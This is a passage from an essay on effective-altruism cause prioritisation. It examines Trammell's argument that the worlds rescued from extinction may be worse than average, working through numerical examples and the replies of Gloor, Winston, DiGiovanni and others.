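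Lukas Gloor (2018) makes a similar criticism in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*. He argues that if careful, altruistic thinkers end up in control, they will already have avoided most bad outcomes. He expects most future suffering to come from cases where things unexpectedly pass a point of no return and compassionate people lose control. He still thinks option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, partly because our descendants will know more than we do and may find that we have misjudged the risks.

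Winston (2023), in *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, applied the criticism to the question of which world gets saved. People in a terrible future are unlikely to be able or motivated to reflect carefully and agree to stop, since a world where they could do so would probably not have become so terrible. Winston also quotes Anthony DiGiovanni's point that if people settle space before reflecting together on their values, the distances between settlements could make later agreement very hard. A commenter on the post added that survival also leaves open the option of losing control and causing a worst-case future.

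This criticism applies most strongly to the worst futures. In a world that is merely badly governed, reformers may still have some power, and the chance to change course could be worth much more than in Brauner and Grosse-Holz's indifferent case. Winston recommends putting some effort into preventing the worst outcomes in advance and improving the future we get if humanity survives, and explicitly does not conclude that we should consider increasing the risk of extinction.

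## Whether the argument can guide a choice

Readers proposed uses for *Which World Gets Saved* within two days of its publication. One guessed that careful analysis would shift attention from nuclear weapons to AI and, within AI safety, reduce the emphasis on methods that might produce "almost aligned" AI, whose goals come close to ours without matching them. The usual worry is that such an AI might keep people or other minds in existence and treat them badly, whereas an AI indifferent to us might leave a future worth roughly nothing. The reader expected these changes to resemble those advised by negative utilitarians, who care mainly about reducing suffering, but to be much less extreme.

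The comment gives no argument for ranking AI above nuclear weapons. The ranking would follow if narrowly avoiding a nuclear war were worse news about humanity than narrowly avoiding an AI takeover. But a badly run world is probably also more likely to lose control of AI. In that case, we should discount the value of both kinds of work, and the ranking might not change.

Another reader asked whether Trammell's idea was a form of mission hedging, which means choosing investments that pay off most when money does the most good. For example, a charity that works to prevent nuclear war might buy shares in arms manufacturers because the shares rise when war becomes more likely. Trammell hadn't thought of the connection but agreed with it.

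Trammell's argument complicates the charity's decision, because the worlds with the most extinction risk to remove may have the least valuable futures. In the milder version of the nuclear example, a peaceful world has a 0.1% risk of nuclear extinction and a future worth +10, and a violent world has a 2% risk and a future worth +2. Removing the risk is worth 0.01 in the peaceful world and 0.04 in the violent one, so the charity should still want more money in the violent world. If the violent world's future is worth −10, the charity's work does harm there, and that is the world in which the shares pay out.

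The bioterrorism example described earlier is easier to apply, because it concerns which defence to build rather than whether the world is worth saving. Suppose that in a dangerous world, people willing and able to cause extinction will make five attempts, each with a 50% chance of success. Humanity has a 3% chance of surviving them all. A defence that stops only the first attempt raises this to 6%, while a broad defence that halves the danger of every attempt raises it to 24%. In a world where nobody makes an attempt, both defences are useless, so the choice between them should depend entirely on the dangerous world.

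### Gloor's doubts

In January 2022, Lukas Gloor commented that he often used Trammell's reasoning when comparing ways to improve the long-term future, but wasn't sure he ever got useful conclusions from it. He thought this might be because the medium-term effects of new technologies are hard to predict. He also suggested that the argument could undermine itself, because it matters most when we are very unsure what kind of world we live in, and people that unsure are badly placed to have much impact. In 2018, the reader who favoured AI over nuclear weapons had similarly doubted that more than a few days' study would be worthwhile, because it would soon run into questions such as whether a society recovering from a nearly fatal biological attack would be better or worse placed to build a great future.

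These are good reasons to expect little precision, but they don't justify going back to the usual calculation. Multiplying the average reduction in risk by the average value of the future assumes that their covariance is zero, which is also a guess.

Gloor also wondered whether there was "something a bit fishy" about imagining only the worlds where one's own contribution is decisive. Ordinary expected value already gives those worlds all the weight, because an effort adds no value where it changes nothing. In the nuclear example, all the value comes from the 670 worlds, out of 100,000, that nuclear war would have ended. This calculation is purely causal and requires no unusual decision theory.

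Gloor's suspicion still has some merit, because most efforts change something even when they aren't decisive. In the milder nuclear example, the 670 rescued worlds are worth 1,900 units in total. If the effort also made each of the other 99,330 futures worse by 0.02 units, or about a quarter of one percent, perhaps by drawing talented people away from other work, it would do more harm than good. Someone who considered only the rescued worlds would miss this harm.

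Gloor suggested using the argument to find efforts that work well together. Research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals we intend, is most likely to be decisive in worlds where the problem is neither too easy nor too hard. In those worlds, some people would build misaligned AI if they didn't have the researchers' help. The research is therefore more valuable if others are also making developers more safety-conscious and helping careful teams take the lead. As with the bioterrorism example, using the argument this way doesn't require anyone to estimate the value of the far future.

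### What your own choice tells you

Trammell's post separately asks whether our choice to reduce existential risk should affect our estimate of how good the future will be. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would lead us to expect the best outcomes if we learned we had taken it. Causal decision theory considers only what the action would cause.

When a reader asked him to explain, Trammell described a case in which saving the world would do more harm than good on average, but seeing yourself try to save it would be good news about the future. Evidential decision theory could then recommend trying, even though causal decision theory rejected it.

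The original nuclear example, with futures worth +10 and −10, illustrates this. Suppose you are equally likely to work on the problem or not, and the work would eliminate the risk of nuclear extinction. You start out 70% confident that the world is peaceful. Because people in peaceful worlds are slightly more inclined to do such work, you would be 71% confident if you found yourself doing it and 69% confident if you didn't.

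| | Expected value if you do the work | Expected value if you don't |
|---|---|---|
| Causal: confidence stays at 70% | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| Evidential: confidence is 71% or 69% | 4.20 | 3.86 |

The causal theorist declines the work because it can't make the world more peaceful and would mostly save violent worlds, but the evidential theorist does it because doing it is a sign of a peaceful world. A shift of about 0.13 percentage points each way in confidence that the world is peaceful would change the evidential theorist's decision, so that decision is very sensitive to how much evidence one person's choice provides.

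Someone who already knows their own motives, and how common such motives are, may learn little more about humanity from acting on them. If people work on nuclear risk mainly in worlds where war is close, choosing that work could instead be evidence that war is close. One reader thought that our efforts to restrain malicious people were evidence that others would restrain them in future. Trammell declined to take a stand, for fear of starting "a big decision theory debate".

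The discount for rescued worlds still applies under causal decision theory. In the table, the causal theorist is the one who refuses to prevent the nuclear war. The discount comes from the kinds of world in which the effort would make a difference, regardless of what choosing to make the effort reveals about the world.

### What would take our place

The value of a rescue is the value of the saved world minus the value of whatever would have followed the catastrophe. In a 2021 comment, TianyiQ called this the question of "which world gets precluded". TianyiQ is probably Tianyi Qiu, an AI alignment researcher who uses the same name on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

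Qiu's comment compares four worlds that we might prevent: a shattered, lifeless Earth; an Earth where another intelligent species replaces us after a pandemic; a universe that misaligned AI sets out to conquer; and a world where humans survive but fail to achieve their potential. Qiu was highly unsure how to rank them, but guessed that the world where humans fail to achieve their potential was the worst, followed by the world after the pandemic, the AI's world and the lifeless Earth. Ranking the lifeless Earth as the least bad suggests that he expected the other three to be worse than nothing.

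If a replacement's future would be good, however, preventing our extinction could do harm even when every possible future is worth having. In the milder nuclear example, the average future is worth +7.6, but the worlds that nuclear war would end are worth only +2.8 on average because most are violent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that another species builds a civilisation after our extinction, and this species is no more likely than average to be violent. The replacement is then worth 0.5 × 7.6, or +3.8, on average, which is more than the +2.8 for the world we would save.

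That result depends on valuing the other species' future as highly as ours, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect that we would prefer our own. If we valued it half as highly, the replacement would be worth +1.9 and preventing the war would be good again. MacAskill and Trammell's estimate that another species would more likely than not build a civilisation also assumes that only humans die out, but a nuclear war might kill many of the animals that could have succeeded us.

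They adjust both parts of their model for the possibility that another civilisation would replace ours. Surviving is higher than people usually think, because another civilisation might arise on Earth after a pandemic that killed only humans. Flourishing is lower, because aliens might otherwise have used some of the resources we would use. To measure the difference we make, we have to subtract the value those aliens would have created.

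Suppose the expected future is worth 10 units and the best feasible one 100, so Flourishing is 10%. Suppose also that aliens would use half of our resources if we were absent, would use them as well as we would on average, and would split any contested resources evenly with us. Our presence deprives them of a quarter of the resources, from which they would have produced 2.5 units of value. Subtracting 2.5 from both figures leaves 7.5 out of 97.5, and Flourishing falls to about 7.7%.

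An AI takeover might be worse than extinction, because an AI that filled space with worthless structures would take resources from aliens who might have used them well. Preventing such a takeover would therefore be worth more than the human future alone.

### Surviving worlds and rescued worlds

Someone who wants to improve the future we get if we survive should consider the worlds that survive, while someone who wants to prevent extinction should consider the worlds that only their effort would save. These two sets of worlds can be very different, especially when survival is unlikely.

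The next table uses the well-run and badly run worlds from MacAskill and Trammell's example, where Flourishing is 19% and 1% respectively. Their original risks are 2% and 38%, which average 20%. In the last column, the risks are 98.1% and 99.9%, which average 99%. In both columns, the effort removes the same proportion of the risk from each kind of world.

| | Average risk of 20% | Average risk of 99% |
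|---|---|---|
| Flourishing in worlds that survive without help | 12% | 18% |
| Flourishing in worlds that the effort rescues | 1.9% | 9.9% |

When almost every world is doomed, the fact that yours needed saving is very weak evidence about how good it is, so a rescued world is nearly as good as the average one, at 10%. But surviving without help is, in that case, strong evidence that a world is well run. The discount for rescued worlds is therefore largest when some worlds are much safer than others, and it almost disappears for someone who thinks catastrophe is close to certain everywhere.

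According to the LessWrong post on unlikely survival, worlds that survive against the odds also tend to differ greatly from one another, which makes it harder to find a change that would improve them all. If survival depended only on a lucky random setting at the start of training one AI system, the surviving worlds would instead be ordinary in every other way. But stranger explanations are probably more common, according to the post.

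Survival can even be evidence about ethics. In one of the post's examples, someone is unsure whether animals matter as much as humans and whether we can build machines as intelligent as humans. Both answers depend partly on whether humans are special. If such machines are the main danger, survival is evidence that we can't build them, and therefore that humans are special and animals matter less. With the post's numbers, the person's confidence that animals matter as much as humans falls from 59% to 34%.

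A decisive rescue from an AI takeover would have the opposite effect. It would suggest that humans are less special and that animals matter more, because a takeover would have been possible only if we could build very capable machines. The same person should therefore use different moral credences to value work that prevents a takeover than to value work that improves the future after we survive.

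### Whether anyone can know the sign

All these adjustments assume that we can at least roughly estimate the values involved. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that we can't. He uses "unawareness" to mean that we have never thought of some of the possibilities that matter and understand others only in outline.

His method begins with a list of the possibilities we can think of, plus a catch-all for everything else. He divides each possibility into more specific versions and gives each version a value. Where we can't work out from the evidence how likely the versions are, he keeps every reasonable set of probabilities instead of choosing one. One action is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under all of these sets. If each action has the higher expected value under some sets, we can't compare the two and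 should suspend judgement.

Suppose, in the nuclear example, that a violent future might be worth −10 or +2, and we can't tell from the evidence whether the probabilities are 80% and 20% or the reverse.

| Chance that a violent future is worth −10 | Average value of worlds an asteroid would end | Average value of worlds nuclear extinction would end |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +4.7 | −5.8 |
| 20% | +6.9 | +0.7 |

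We can't say whether preventing nuclear extinction is good, because it is good on one of the two sets of probabilities and bad on the other. But preventing extinction by asteroid is good on both sets, and on both it is better than removing the same amount of nuclear risk. We could therefore use Trammell's argument to choose between the two causes even if we couldn't use it to decide whether reducing nuclear risk was worth supporting at all.

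DiGiovanni would not expect this comparison to hold once we account more fully for what we don't know. An effort does good only if the outcome it aims at is better and it brings that outcome about without side effects that outweigh the benefit. Trammell's argument casts doubt on the first condition. The second can also fail, because technology that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it.

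He gives two reasons why more analysis won't remove the problem. However finely we divide the possibilities, each category will still contain very different futures. And the possibilities we have thought of may be a biased sample of those that matter, because we notice the ones that interest us or make our plans look good. We can't assume that the ones we have missed cancel out. When we discover a new danger in a plan, for example, we should also revise our estimate of the dangers we haven't discovered, and it is unclear by how much.

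Trammell's post is an example of such a discovery. His point is simple but was new even to MacAskill and Ord, and it could reverse the value of preventing a catastrophe. Three of DiGiovanni's posts from 2025 link to *Which World Gets Saved*. In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) mentions a history of considerations that reversed earlier conclusions as one reason to expect more such considerations.

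He claims only that concern for the total good of everyone, everywhere and at all times, gives us no reason to prefer one action to another. We may still have reasons to be honest or compassionate, or to help particular people.

### Replies to DiGiovanni

Some critics reply that our judgements about the total good only have to be slightly better than chance. DiGiovanni answers that we have no direct evidence that they are, and that success at short-term forecasting is only weak evidence that we can judge consequences on such a scale.

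*The Train to Arbitraryland*, a short story published on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, is about where our understanding becomes too coarse to act on. Its passengers must get off a train before it reaches a country where people's beliefs about the total good are no better justified than the opposite beliefs. At the first stop, they must decide whether to press a button that would certainly cause human extinction. Later stops involve more realistic choices, such as whether to prevent an American first strike on Russia or persuade the US government to spend more on nuclear non-proliferation.

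In the story, each stop adds ways for a good intention to go wrong. Preventing forest fires can leave more fuel for a later and worse fire. Similarly, preventing a nuclear war might increase the risk of extinction in the long run, because people who rebuilt civilisation after that war might be much better at avoiding the next one. An experienced passenger gets off before any realistic stop but can't say exactly where the border is.

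The story shows that DiGiovanni needs an argument about the choices people really face, because his conclusion is implausible for the extinction button. His test is whether the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details, but the story doesn't identify a realistic action that passes it. As one commenter noted, the clearest cases are clear only because their descriptions include the long-term consequences.

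A stronger reply is that we can make impartial choices even though we can't estimate the total good. In *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, Impartial Partially (2026) proposes comparing two actions from the point of view of each person they might affect. We set aside everyone for whom it is unclear which action is better, and add up the gains and losses of everyone else. DiGiovanni and three co-authors considered this method in 2025 but rejected it in favour of one that compares the actions for groups of people.

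Their objection uses a case with three people. Action A gives the first person 1 unit of welfare and one of the other two 10 units. Action B gives the first person nothing and gives 20 units to whichever of the other two would have got nothing under A. We have no idea which of the other two each action would help, so the method sets those two people aside and chooses A for the first person's sake. Yet B is certain to produce more welfare in total, 20 units against 11. *Impartial Partially* accepts this result on the grounds that moral reasons come from individual people, and only the first person has a clear reason to prefer either action.

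That is a serious drawback, but the method gives us a reason to prevent nuclear extinction even when we can't tell whether the rescued future would be good. Nearly everyone alive today would be better off without a nuclear war. People who would exist only if humanity survived are harder to include, because philosophers disagree about whether existing can be better for someone than never existing. If we set them aside, the case for preventing extinction counts about eight billion people instead of Bostrom's 10^16 or more. Trammell's correction then no longer affects the decision, but we also can't use Bostrom's calculation to support preventing extinction. DiGiovanni says that anyone who accepts this kind of reasoning should arguably give priority to causes with nearer-term benefits.
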